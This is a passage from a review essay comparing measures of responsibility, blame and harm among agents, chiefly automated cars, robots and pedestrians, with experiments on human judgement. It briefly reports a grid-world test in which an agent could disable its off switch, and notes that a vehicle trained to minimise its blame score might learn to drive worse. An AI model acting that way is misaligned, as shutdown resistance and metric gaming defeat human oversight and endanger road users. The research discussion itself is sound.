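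Friedenberg and Halpern set three conditions for dividing a group's blameworthiness among its members. The shares must add up to the group's total (efficiency). Renaming the agents must not change their shares (symmetry). If an agent adds at least as much to every group's blameworthiness in one situation as in another, its share must be at least as large in the first situation (strong monotonicity). H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value satisfies all three.

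In their example, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill, and five members vote no. One of the five believes that each of the others had a 60 per cent chance of voting yes. She thinks that *n* members together could have raised everyone's chance by 5*n* percentage points at a cost of 100*n*, and that changing her own vote would have cost her another 2,000. Given these beliefs, the committee's blameworthiness is 0.390 and hers is 0.073. If she thought changing her vote would have cost only 500, hers would be 0.120. A member who holds the same beliefs but votes yes still has a blameworthiness of 0.022, because she could have put pressure on the others.

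An individual's blameworthiness can rise while the group's falls. If the first member thinks pressure would have added only 3*n* points, the committee's blameworthiness drops to 0.317 but hers rises slightly to 0.079, because what she could do alone matters more when the group is less effective.

Each of these figures depends on one member's beliefs and costs. The shares add up to the group's total only if the investigator uses the same beliefs and costs for every member, but the drivers in a crash usually have different ones.

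### Properties that cannot all hold

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) examines other properties one might want in a division of blame. It divides a team's shortfall, the difference between the best average result the team could achieve and the average result it does achieve. In one experiment, four agents repeatedly choose between an upper and a lower route, and the team succeeds only if at least *m* of them choose the lower one. All four always choose the upper one. The following table gives the total blame under each method as a multiple of the shortfall, calculated from the methods' definitions.

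| Method | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Banzhaf index | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Average participation | 1 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Marginal contribution changes one agent's behavior at a time, so it assigns each of the four agents blame for the whole shortfall when any one of them could have fixed it, and no blame to anyone when fixing it would have taken two. The Banzhaf index works like the Shapley value but gives every group the same weight, so the shares may not add up to the total. Average participation, the researchers' own method, never assigns too much blame in total, but it assigns less the more coordination success requires.

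They developed it because the Shapley value lacks performance monotonicity. This property means that if an agent changes its behaviour and the team does at least as well, with everyone else behaving as before, the agent's blame should not increase. They prove that no method can have this property together with efficiency, symmetry and invariance. Invariance means that an agent who contributes nothing to the shortfall gets no blame.

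An example with two drivers shows why. Suppose an ambulance can get through only if both pull over, and the first driver doesn't. If the second driver pulls over, she contributes nothing to the delay, so by invariance she gets no blame, and by efficiency the first driver gets all of it. If she also stays in the way, the two drivers are in the same position, so by symmetry each gets half. But the ambulance is stuck whatever she does, so performance monotonicity requires her blame to be the same in both cases, which contradicts the other three properties.

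Performance monotonicity seems the right property to give up here, because most people would blame her more for staying in the way. The property holds everyone else's behaviour fixed while one agent's changes, and that comparison fails in overdetermined cases.

Giving it up is a problem for anyone who uses blame to train or reward agents. In another experiment by Triantafyllou and colleagues, one agent could override another's moves at a penalty. The team did best when this agent had an accurate model of the other, but the agent's Shapley value was lowest when its model was less accurate. An automated vehicle trained to minimise its Shapley value might therefore learn to drive worse.

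Investigators rarely know exactly how the agents behave, so the researchers also consider a rule, named after the jurist William Blackstone, that uncertainty about the agents' behaviour must never increase anyone's blame. Giving each agent the lowest blame consistent with the evidence satisfies this rule but leaves some of the shortfall unassigned. In the researchers' experiments, the methods that assigned more blame in total were typically less robust to uncertainty.

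### When the others respond

In group FeAR, nobody reacts to a changed action within the time window. In real traffic, if the car in front had slowed earlier, the driver behind would probably have slowed too. Some of the benefit would then have come from the first car's lower speed and some from the second driver's response.

In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) divide the effect of changing an action into two parts. To measure the part that comes through the agents' responses, they keep the original action and calculate how the outcome would have differed if all the agents had later acted as they would have after the changed action. The rest of the effect comes through changes in the situation itself.

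Their main example is a simulated patient with sepsis, whom a clinician treats with advice from an AI system. The treatment fails, but it would have had an 82 per cent chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI at one particular step. They attribute 45.6 per cent of the effect of overriding the AI to how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and 54.4 per cent to the patient's condition.

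The effects of the agents' responses cannot be measured one agent at a time, because the separate effects may not add up to the combined effect. Across 8,728 alternative actions in failed treatments, the sum of the clinician's and the AI's separate effects differed from their combined effect by up to 95 per cent. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore use the Shapley value, which divides the combined effect into a share for each agent.

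They suggest this could refine judgements of blame. If the clinician could not have been expected to foresee the AI's responses, the part of the effect that came through those responses should not count against her. In the example, this leaves her with 73.5 per cent of the blame. The same reasoning might apply to a driver who could not have known how an automated car behind her would react. But the method would require a causal model of how every party responds, with assumptions about chance that the researchers admit often fail in practice.

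### Gaps and gluts

A responsibility gap occurs when a group is responsible for an outcome but none of its members is individually responsible. George and colleagues define a version of this gap for causal responsibility. Individual FeAR produces such a gap in the case of the corridor robots. The opposite mistake, a glut, is to hold too many agents responsible, such as everyone who happened to be in the corridor.

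*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) uses a stricter test, under which an agent is responsible for an outcome if it could have prevented that outcome whatever the others did. When two factories kill the fish in a river with pollution that the fish would have survived from either one alone, each factory could have saved the fish by not polluting, so both are responsible. Jiang and Naumov call this diffusion and warn that it lets each party blame the other.

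They also describe a crash in which Naumov's uncle braked for a yellow light and a lorry ran into his car. In their model, only the uncle is responsible, because he could have driven on and the lorry could not have stopped in time. The model starts when the light changes, so it leaves out how closely the lorry was following.

The corridor robots resemble another of their examples, in which a prisoner escapes execution only if a board and a governor both support clemency. If both refuse, neither could have saved the prisoner alone, so nobody is responsible. The same is true if the board decides first and refuses, because the governor can no longer change the outcome and the board could not have guaranteed a better one.

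Taking turns can close a responsibility gap when the agents merely failed to coordinate. Suppose two people walk towards each other, each steps aside without knowing which way the other will go, and they collide. Neither could have guaranteed a safe passage, so neither is responsible. If one has to choose first and the other can see that choice, the second can always avoid a collision and is solely responsible if one happens.

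Checking whether a set of rules leaves any gaps is computationally hard, even when each agent acts once and in a fixed order. Jiang and Naumov show that when a logical formula describes the rules, the problem is complete for the third level of the polynomial hierarchy, one level above finding causes in general causal models. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) cites a result by Braham and van Hees that, in one kind of group decision, only a dictatorship avoids both gaps and "fragmentation", in which different people are responsible for different aspects of the outcome. Jiang and Naumov note that this does not hold for group decisions in general.

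The Shapley value leaves none of the group's blameworthiness unassigned, because the members' shares must add up to the group's total. The philosopher David Cooper would object that this assumes the total can be divided among the members. Friedenberg and Halpern report his comparison with a stew, whose flavour comes from how the ingredients combine and not from a fixed amount that each one adds. Even when a division makes sense, it may not be useful for setting penalties. If the 100 fishermen are alike and their group's blameworthiness is 1, each gets 1/100, and a penalty in that proportion might not stop any of them from overfishing again.

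## Signed, one-sided and magnitude measures

The Shapley value divides one effect among several actors. A different problem is how to add up one actor's effects on several people when the actor leaves some worse off and others better off, as with the car that brakes for a child.

A signed measure treats worsening as positive and improvement as negative, so the two can cancel out. A one-sided measure counts worsening and treats every improvement as zero. A magnitude measure records the size of an effect regardless of direction.

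Suppose a car can choose between three manoeuvres, which affect a cyclist and a van driver as follows. As in FeAR, a positive value means that the person loses options.

| Manoeuvre | Effect on cyclist | Effect on van driver | Signed sum | One-sided sum | Magnitude sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.4 | −0.9 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

A car that minimises the signed sum picks A, because the van driver's gain outweighs the cyclist's loss of 40 per cent of her options. Minimising the one-sided sum rules out A but leaves a tie between B and C, because that sum leaves out C's benefit to the van driver. A car that minimises the magnitude sum picks B, passing up C even though C helps the van driver and makes nobody worse off.

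If h is the total worsening and b is the total improvement, the signed sum is h − b, the one-sided sum is h and the magnitude sum is h + b. No single sum determines both h and b. For A, h is 0.4 and b is 0.9, so the signed sum is −0.5. A manoeuvre that helps the van driver by 0.5 and leaves the cyclist no worse off has the same signed sum.

### Influence without a direction

A magnitude measure suits the question of how much control somebody has. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, ask this about people who work with automated systems. They define a person's causal responsibility as the share of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the automation's part is known:

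responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the action that the whole system finally takes, and Y is the automation's information and recommendations. H is Shannon entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable something is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event that always happens has an entropy of 0. H(Z | Y) is the average uncertainty about Z that remains when someone knows Y. The ratio is 0 if the automation's output completely determines the final action, and 1 if it gives no information about it. Douer and Meyer assume that the system itself adds no noise, so they attribute all the remaining uncertainty to the person.

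They applied the formula to a simplified weapon system in which an automated module classifies each detected object as a target or not, and an operator with some information of her own decides whether to engage. Her responsibility depended mainly on which of the two was better at recognising targets. When the same values were assigned to the outcomes for both, her responsibility fell below 20 per cent once the module was more than twice as sensitive as she was, and was close to 0 once it was more than three times as sensitive. Her responsibility was higher when the module and the operator differed on how serious each kind of error was. With a module three times as sensitive as the operator, it was under 10 per cent when their thresholds for engaging were similar, but 40 to 50 per cent when the thresholds differed by more than a factor of ten.

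It made no difference whether the operator had to authorise each engagement or could only veto it, because she had the final say either way. Douer and Meyer conclude that keeping a human in the loop does not guarantee her much influence. These figures come from a model of a perfectly rational operator who knows exactly how good the module is, not from observations of real operators.

The formula also gives the same value to causing an outcome and preventing it. For example, two drivers each test an automated car whose decisions they can override. In a long series of tests, the car proposes braking half the time and carrying on half the time, and 10 per cent of its proposals of each kind are mistaken. The first driver overrides all the mistaken proposals and no others, so no final decision is wrong. The second lets the mistakes through and overrides an equal number of sound proposals of each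 kind, so 20 per cent of the final decisions are wrong, twice as many as without any overrides. In both cases, the final decision has an entropy of 1 bit, of which 0.47 bits remain once the proposal is known, so both drivers have a responsibility of 0.47.

This holds whatever numbers are chosen, because entropy is calculated from the probabilities of the outcomes, regardless of what the outcomes are. Two drivers who always did the opposite of each other, one braking whenever the other carried on, would have identical scores.

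Some extreme values are odd too. A driver who decides by tossing a coin has a responsibility of 1. A driver who carries on regardless of what the car proposes has no score, because the outcome never varies and the formula divides zero by zero. A driver who relies on her own eyes but always reaches the same decision as the car scores 0. This is a kind of overdetermination, since she would have made that decision without the car. Douer and Meyer want to measure the person's unique contribution, averaged over many future occasions, so her score of 0 suits their purpose of comparing designs, but it would be of little help to someone investigating a single crash.

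The sum of squared FeAR values is also a magnitude measure, because −0.5 counts as much as 0.5. George and colleagues used it in 2023 to find the weakest and strongest interactions among 10,000 random lane scenes. Squaring was sensible for this search because signed values can cancel out. If one agent's effect on another is 0.6 and the other's effect in return is −0.6, the signed sum is 0, the same as for two agents who don't affect each other, but the sum of squares is 0.72. The sum of squares would also be 0.72 if each agent had taken 60 per cent of the other's options. To find aggressive or considerate behaviour, George and colleagues suggest looking for large positive values or consistently negative ones across many agents, both of which depend on the sign. They examined only the scenes with the lowest and highest totals, and other scenes also had a total of zero, so the search doesn't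 show how well the total ranks the thousands of scenes in between.

### Benefit minus harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define a one-sided measure. They compare how well off a person is after an action with how well off that person would have been after a default action, and count only the shortfall:

harm = average of max(0, utility under the default − actual utility)

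benefit = average of max(0, actual utility − utility under the default)

Utility is a number for how well off the person is, and expected values are averages over the uncertainty about what would have happened. They prove that the expected difference in utility between the action and the default equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm. The average effect of an action is therefore a signed measure, and it can be zero or positive even when the expected harm is large.

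Their example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. The survival rate is 80 per cent under both treatments.

| | Average effect on survival | Benefit | Harm | Benefit + harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
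| Treatment 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1, which never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived.

Treatment 2 has a harm of 0.1 only if it is equally likely to kill patients who would have recovered untreated and patients who would not. If it killed only people who would have died anyway, its harm would be 0. If it killed only people who would have recovered, its harm would be 0.2. A clinical trial would give the same results in all three cases, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. A trial is therefore enough to calculate the average effect, but calculating harm requires a causal model or some further assumption. Similarly, if automatic emergency braking reduced the number of injuries, the reduction would not show how many people the system had injured who would otherwise have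 been unhurt.

Richens and colleagues make a decision-maker averse to harm by subtracting λ times the harm from the utility. It then takes 1 + λ units of benefit to offset one unit of harm, or just one unit when λ = 0.

They tested this on a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, which other researchers had fitted to data from randomised trials. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose was 17.3 mg. A lower dose could cut the expected harm by 90 per cent while reducing the average effect by only 2 per cent. No patients took part in the test, so the result depends on the model's accuracy, but it shows that two options with nearly equal average effects can differ greatly in harm.

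Penalising variance, a common way to make decisions more cautious, does not achieve the same thing. In another of their examples, an AI assistant manages an investment for Alice that has an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. It can scale the investment up or down, cancel it and return her $80, or make a clever trade that adds $10 with certainty. An assistant that penalises variance never picks the clever trade, because the trade leaves the variance unchanged, and if it is risk-averse enough, it shrinks or cancels the investment. Variance includes market swings that the assistant did not cause, and it counts upward swings as much as downward ones. A harm-averse assistant never lowers Alice's expected return.

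Richens and colleagues also prove a more general result about any agent that maximises a score based only on the situation, the action and the outcome, and not on what would have happened otherwise. Under mild conditions, the environment can change so that the agent chooses needlessly harmful actions, even if it retrains in the new environment. An action is needlessly harmful if another would have done at least as much good on average with less harm. The theorem does not show how likely such a change is.

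### Failing to help

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, also set improvements to zero, but they use a default level of utility instead of a default action. If an act caused the outcome, the harm relative to some alternative is

harm = max(0, min(default utility, utility under the alternative) − actual utility)

and the harm of the act is the highest value for any alternative. Suppose that the usual tip on a $100 restaurant bill is $20, but the customer has only $5. If she leaves all of it, she does the waiter no harm, because he could not have got more. If she leaves $1, the harm corresponds to the missing $4. If she has $30, any tip of $20 or more is harmless, although $30 would be best for the waiter.

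The default keeps a failure to help from automatically counting as harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) gives an example in which Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but Batman has harmed him only if the default is that Robin has them.

Measuring harm against a default action can be too lenient. Beckers and colleagues point out that if the default is to leave patients untreated, a doctor who treats nobody does no harm. They instead set the default outcome at being cured and compare each treatment with all the alternatives. Treatment 1 then harms 16 per cent of patients, who die after receiving it but would have survived with Treatment 2. Treatment 2 harms 20 per cent. The ranking is the same as before, but the gap is much smaller.

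Richens and colleagues reply that this definition sometimes attributes harm to harmless actions and is too hard to compute except in simple models. For instance, it could not handle their drug example, because the dose varies continuously. Acceleration also varies continuously, so the same objection would apply to traffic.

Beckers and colleagues replace the single default with an interval. Outcomes below it are harms, outcomes above it are benefits, and outcomes inside it are neither. If guests at a child's birthday party are expected to bring a present worth $15 to $20, a $17 present neither harms nor benefits the child. An interval would also be useful for driving, where FeAR has difficulty with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety because the proper response under that model is a range of actions, not a single one. Suppose the permitted manoeuvres leave the driver behind with between five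 and eight safe moves. An analyst could count losses below five and gains above eight. Leaving her four moves would then be a loss of one, leaving her ten would be a gain of two, and leaving her six would be neither.

Beckers and colleagues also give an example about driverless cars. Driving at 80 per cent of the speed limit halves the risk of a fatal accident from one in a million to one in two million per trip, but most people still prefer cars that drive at the limit. An on-time arrival has utility 1, a slightly late one 0.9, and death −1,000,000. With a default of 1, expected harm is lower at the slower speed, so minimising harm favours the slower cars. To match people's preference, Beckers and colleagues treat the smallest probabilities as zero. This works only because it leaves the deaths out of the calculation, which a regulator might consider a mistake.

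### Penalties for side effects

Researchers in AI safety have faced the same choice when designing penalties for side effects, which are meant to stop an agent from disrupting its surroundings while it carries out a task. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which compares how easily the agent can now reach each possible state of the environment with how easily it could have done so after doing nothing. The measure averages the losses in reachability and ignores the gains. In 2019, Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed attainable utility preservation, which gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, possibly random, and penalises any increase or decrease in how well it could achieve them.

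Both groups tested their designs in small grid worlds. With relative reachability and a suitable baseline, the agent avoided pushing a box into a corner where it would be stuck. It also left alone a dish of sushi on its way to a diner, whereas an agent penalised for every irreversible change might have stopped the diner from eating it. One of Turner and colleagues' tests shows why they also count gains. The agent can disable its off switch, which removes none of its options and adds many. The penalty discourages this only when it counts gains as well as losses.

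In 2020, Turner and colleagues applied their method to larger, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. With a single random auxiliary goal, the agent still completed its tasks and caused far fewer side effects. That year, Krakovna and colleagues proposed rewarding agents for staying able to do possible future tasks. They again used a baseline to discourage agents from interfering with others.

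These penalties measure the agent's own options, whereas FeAR measures other people's. An agent that gains many options may be acquiring power its designers did not intend, and that is a reason to penalise gains. The reason doesn't apply to a car that gives a cyclist more room.

Relative reachability also counts each lost state separately, whereas FeAR cancels gains against losses even within one person's options. Suppose a robot crosses from a pedestrian's right to her left, blocking three moves on her left and freeing three on her right. Its FeAR towards her is 0 because she has as many safe moves as before, even though she may have wanted to turn left.

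### Gains and losses that do not match

Adding up FeAR values for different people is also a problem, because FeAR divides the change in someone's safe moves by their baseline count. If an actor reduces someone's safe moves from four to two, its FeAR is (4 − 2)/4, or 0.5. If it increases someone's safe moves from two to four, its FeAR is (2 − 4)/2, or −1. The gain counts for twice as much as the loss, even though both are changes of two moves.

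Suppose a car takes two safe moves from a cyclist who had four and at the same time gives two to a van driver who had two. The signed sum is −0.5, so the car counts as courteous overall, although the cyclist and van driver have six safe moves between them either way. If the car reverses the change in the next time window, and the baseline is now the new situation, the sum is −0.5 again. The van driver's greater need might justify the first score, but the car could pass the same two moves back and forth all day and score as courteous every time.

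The mismatch is greatest in this case, where one count halves and the other doubles. Losing one move in ten scores 0.1 and regaining it scores −0.11, so small changes almost cancel. For changes larger than a doubling, the lower limit of −1 narrows the gap. Going from four moves to one scores 0.75, and going from one to four would score −3 but is cut off at −1. The limit also distorts large gains, because going from two moves to four scores the same as going from two to sixteen. If one person lost all nine of her safe moves while another went from one to two, the signed sum would be 0.

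A simple fix would be to divide by the larger of the two counts. Going from four to two would still score 0.5, and going from two to four would score −0.5. Positive FeAR values would stay the same, and no value could fall below −1, so no cut-off would be needed. Taking the logarithm of the ratio between the counts would also make gains and losses symmetric, but it is infinite when somebody has no safe move left, which is the case that matters most. Both fixes leave open whether one person's gain can make up for another's loss.

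### Courtesy and praise

In their 2025 paper, George and colleagues describe courtesy as a reduction in causal responsibility. When a pedestrian slows down for a robot turning across her path, they say that her responsibility for the robot's trajectory is diminished. They also say that nobody can earn praise without causal influence, and that courtesy is worth encouraging. These claims are hard to reconcile. She would be praised for slowing down, but if slowing down makes her less of a cause than walking on would have, then the more considerate she is, the less basis there is for praising her.

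The difficulty is clearer in a rescue. Suppose a child in the road has five safe moves because a driver braked, and would have had none if the car had carried on. The car's FeAR towards the child is −1, the lowest possible value. But if causal responsibility is how much an action changed someone's situation, the driver's responsibility could hardly be greater.

The negative numbers remain unexplained even if FeAR is about who determines the affected agent's path, as George and colleagues might answer. That is a reasonable use of "responsible", because when the pedestrian holds back, the robot is freer, and its path is more up to the robot and less up to her. But her value is already 0 at the baseline, and she cannot have less than no control over the robot. The robot's responsibility for its own path does not rise to match either, because George and colleagues cap that value at 1.

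The two meanings can lead to different rankings of agents. In one simulation by George and colleagues, three agents walk side by side past a fourth, and all three give it more options than their baseline actions would have. The nearest gives it the most and the farthest the least. George and colleagues conclude that the farthest agent has more causal responsibility towards the fourth than the nearest. This is right if they mean that the farthest was the least courteous, but the order is reversed if they mean how much difference each agent made.

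Specifying what the agent is responsible for resolves the puzzle. The driver who braked is responsible for the moves the child gained and for any that the driver behind lost. The gain could be a basis for praise and the loss for blame, and the size of each effect shows how much causal influence the driver had. Praise and blame also depend on knowledge and motive. A driver who pulls over to let a cyclist pass does her a kindness, while one who turns off to buy petrol does not, even if both free the same amount of road for her.

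### Keeping losses and gains apart

An analyst can avoid most of these problems by reporting h and b separately, with the values for each person. For manoeuvre A, the report would give a loss of 0.4 for the cyclist and a gain of 0.9 for the van driver. Readers can calculate a signed, one-sided or magnitude sum from those figures, which they could not recover from a single sum. Where the measure counts moves, it also helps to list which moves each person lost and gained, since the robot that crossed in front of the pedestrian would otherwise appear to have had no effect on her.

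An investigator may be able to stop there, but an automated car has to choose. Its designers therefore need a rule for weighing losses against gains, and with separate figures they have to state that rule. If they give losses 1 + λ times the weight of gains, as Richens and colleagues do, the car picks A when λ is below 0.5 and C when it is above. It never picks B, because C helps the van driver and takes nothing from the cyclist.

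## How the measures compare with human judgement and crash records

No instrument can confirm that one car had a 0.2 share in another's situation, so an analyst has to test a responsibility number indirectly. If a FeAR value implies that the driver behind lost half of her safe accelerations, engineers could check on a test track whether those accelerations would have ended in a collision. To decide whether lost accelerations are the right thing to count, which a track test can't show, the analyst could compare the numbers with people's judgements or with what police and insurers concluded, or see whether high values tend to come before crashes.

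### Testing by intuition

None of the three FeAR papers compares the measure with human judgement or crash records. The scenes are all constructed or simulated, no participants rated them, and George and colleagues judged the values by whether they made sense. The 2023 paper says that a formal evaluation might be necessary later, and the 2026 paper acknowledges that using simple moves and agents that don't adapt limits how far its results apply to real interactions. No later study appears to have tested FeAR with participants or recordings.

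Intuition is also a lenient test. When a robot cuts off a pedestrian and gets a positive value, George and colleagues count the agreement in the measure's favour. When a car that slows down scores as assertive and one that speeds up scores as courteous, they conclude that intuition had missed something. They may be right in both cases, but it is hard to see what result could have counted against the measure.

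A rival measure passes the same kind of test with very different numbers. *Responsibility and Engagement* (2025) evaluates robots that move among people. Its first example has a robot and a person, Alice, on a head-on collision course. If neither acts to avoid the collision, they crash, and each has a responsibility of 0 per cent. In a second version, Alice makes room, and her responsibility is 100 per cent while the robot's is 0. "Responsibility" here means roughly an agent's share of the work of avoiding the collision. FeAR with a baseline of constant speed would probably give Alice a negative value for making room, which George and colleagues would describe as reduced responsibility.

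Both results look sensible because the measure in *Responsibility and Engagement* concerns who resolved the conflict, while FeAR concerns who restricted whom. *Responsibility and Engagement* says that its number has no direct normative interpretation, although a value of zero typically goes with unfriendly behaviour. Under FeAR, an agent gets zero for doing exactly what others expect.

Comparing measures with one another doesn't settle much either. In the 2026 scene where a robot crosses the path of seven pedestrians, the rank correlation between individual FeAR and the Shapley values ranged from 0.22 to 1.00 for the six agents for which George and colleagues could calculate it. Both rankings come from the same counts of safe moves, so even perfect agreement would not have shown that safe moves are the right thing to count.

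### Simple physics and an election

Psychologists have tested the counterfactual idea itself much more thoroughly. Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues modelled people's causal judgements about simple physical events by assuming that people mentally simulate the physics to work out what would otherwise have happened.

*Causal Judgment in the Wild* applies the same approach to the 2020 US presidential election. Its model predicted people's judgements about what caused Joe Biden's victory using only election forecasts and the list of states he won. Since forecasters build their models to predict, not explain, the paper suggests that people may single out causes partly to tell others what will matter next time. For example, someone who hears that Biden won because of Pennsylvania learns that Pennsylvania might decide the next election too.

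These results favour measures that compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. They count against the entropy measure for people working with automation, at least as a model of causal judgement, because it gives the same score to a driver who corrects mistakes and one who does not.

These results give less support to the details of FeAR. Forecasts are probabilities, while FeAR treats every move as equally likely. The election study also covered only one outcome, Biden's victory, so it can't show whether people care about lost options or which baseline action suits a driver.

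### Players who might have saved the team

Experiments have tested Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility more directly. This measure is 1/(k + 1) when k other facts must change before an act is decisive. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) reviews two earlier experiments with team games and adds a third.

In the first experiment, each participant joined three hypothetical teammates in estimating the number of triangles in a complicated figure, then rated every player's responsibility for the result from 0 to 10. When one correct answer was enough to win, each successful player got less credit if more players had succeeded, as the degree of responsibility predicts. Similarly, when one bad answer was enough to lose, each player who failed got less blame if more players had failed.

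But participants also assigned more blame for larger errors when the extra size didn't affect the result. If the team lost whenever somebody was off by more than two, a player who was off by four got more blame than one who was off by three. A degree of responsibility that only counts changes can't reflect this difference. FeAR does grade actions by size, but it measures their effect on someone else rather than how badly the actor performed.

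The second experiment used a team of four in which players C and D both had to succeed, along with at least one of A and B. To succeed, a player had to click on a moving dot a certain number of times. Observers blamed A more for a loss when C had succeeded than when B had. Three players failed in each case, so observers were not dividing a fixed amount of blame equally among those who failed. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility explains the difference. A's degree is 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second, because A is closer to being decisive in the first.

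When all four players failed, observers blamed C and D more than A and B. The degree of responsibility doesn't explain this difference, since it is 1/3 for everyone. Lagnado and colleagues explain it by counting the ways in which each player could have become decisive. A could have become decisive in one way, if C and D had both succeeded. C could have become decisive in two ways, if D had succeeded along with either A or B.

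The Shapley value gets both results in the right order without modification. When all four fail, it gives C and D 5/12 each and A and B 1/12 each. When only C succeeds, A's share is 1/6, and when only B succeeds, it is 0. This is modest evidence that averaging over orders captures something in people's judgements. However, Lagnado and colleagues report that people are willing to hold several players fully responsible for the same result, which is impossible when shares must add up to 1.

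The third experiment had 40 participants, recruited online. Before anybody played, they rated how critical player A was to the team's result. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the scores from a simple rule, which gives a player full marks if the team can't win without that player, and otherwise divides the marks equally among the players who could fill in for one another. The correlation was 0.62 for a model based on the probability that the player would turn out to be decisive.

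Participants then saw the results and rated A's responsibility. For teams with the same task, they rated A more responsible when A had been decisive (t(39) = 6.63, p < 0.001). When the tasks differed, a player's importance beforehand could outweigh whether the player had been decisive. If everyone had failed, participants held A more responsible when all the players had needed to succeed than when one success would have been enough. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility predicts the reverse, since for a team of four it is 1/4 in the first case and 1 in the second.

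The two robots that trap a pedestrian in a corridor resemble a team in which everyone has to succeed, because she keeps her options only if both robots stay put. The crash behind the braking car resembles a team in which one success is enough, because either gentler braking or a longer gap would have prevented it. If people judged traffic as they judged the team games, they would hold each robot more responsible than each driver. Chockler and Halpern's degree and the one-at-a-time test both rank the drivers above the robots, and the Shapley value is the same for both.

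I wouldn't rely on this too heavily, because the players had a common goal and knew the rules, while strangers on a road have no joint task or agreed idea of who is critical. Still, individual FeAR's value of 0 for each robot is furthest from what the participants' answers suggest.

*Plural Causes* examined how people judge claims of the form "A and B caused the outcome". In two experiments, people's judgement of the pair was not a simple combination of their separate judgements of A and B, while counterfactual models could account for many of the answers. This favours calculating a group's effect directly, as group FeAR does, over adding up its members' values.

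### Drivers who took over too late

Team games leave out the duties that come with driving. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, studied a situation in which duty and ability come apart. (Niek Beckers, who led this study, is not the Beckers who worked with Chockler and Halpern on harm. Cavalcante Siebert is a co-author of all three FeAR papers.)

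In one study, 250 people each read one of five short stories, with 50 readers per story. In every story, a partially automated car drives itself without trouble for a long time, then meets a situation it can't handle and signals the driver to take over immediately. The driver fails to take over, and the car crashes. In one story, the driver had been paying attention. In the other four, the driver had been looking at the entertainment system or daydreaming, for either a short or a long time. Readers rated the driver's awareness, the driver's ability to intervene, and the responsibility of the driver, the car and the manufacturer, all on 100-point scales.

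The driver got most of the blame in every version. In the researchers' statistical model, the car's responsibility was 65 points below the driver's and the manufacturer's was 56 points below. Distraction raised the driver's responsibility by about 10 points. Readers judged a distracted driver to be about 31 points less aware, and understood that less awareness meant less ability to avoid the crash. But the driver's perceived ability had no significant effect on blame, and no blame shifted to the car or its manufacturer.

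Readers also made no significant distinction between a driver who chose to look away and one whose mind wandered, or between short and long distractions. The finding about length may be weaker than it looks, because the published summary of the stories describes both the short and the long daydream as lasting "a few seconds".

Edmond Awad and colleagues, whom Beckers and colleagues cite, had earlier found a similar asymmetry. When a human driver and an automated system make the same mistake and both fail to avoid a crash, people blame the human more. If either could have prevented the crash alone, Chockler and Halpern's degree and the Shapley value both treat them alike, because each is equally decisive. People do shift the blame to the car or its maker if the driver cannot override it, but they seem to make little allowance for a driver whose control is merely poor.

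George and colleagues interpret the diagonal value in FeAR as an agent's responsibility for its own trajectory. If other road users have left a driver almost no safe moves by the time she regains control, her value is close to 0, whereas the readers would probably have put her near the top of the scale. The readers may have been answering a different question, though, because Beckers and colleagues deliberately asked about responsibility in a broad sense that covered legal, causal, moral and role responsibility. A reader who thinks that drivers must always stay alert can blame the driver for breaking that duty, however little she could do at the end.

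Beckers and colleagues argue that responsibility should not exceed ability, and conclude that people expect too much of drivers who supervise automation. On that view, public judgement is not the standard, and a measure that disagreed with it might be the better one. A designer who wants to predict whom the public will blame needs a measure that matches public judgement, but an investigator who relies on such a measure needs a separate reason to think that the judgement is sound.

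Drivers' own sense of responsibility is no more reliable as a guide. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) tested the hypothesis that people driving with partial automation would rate their responsibility in line with how often they took over and how far the car strayed from its reference path. The data supported neither link. Exploratory analysis suggested that the ratings rose with slower reactions in one driving mode and with stronger steering in another, perhaps because drivers notice large or late interventions more. If so, a driver who avoids a crash with a slight early correction feels less responsible than one who steers sharply at the last moment, even if both corrections made the same difference. The paper concludes that objective measures are needed.

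### Starting a conflict and responding to it

An analyst can assign roles instead of calculating shares. The initiator is the road user whose unexpected move starts the conflict, and the responder is the one who has to react. A road user can have both roles in one event. For example, a driver who brakes for a child is the responder in relation to the child and the initiator in relation to the driver behind.

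A reconstruction can show what each role contributed. The analyst replaces one vehicle with a simulated driver and checks whether the crash still happens.

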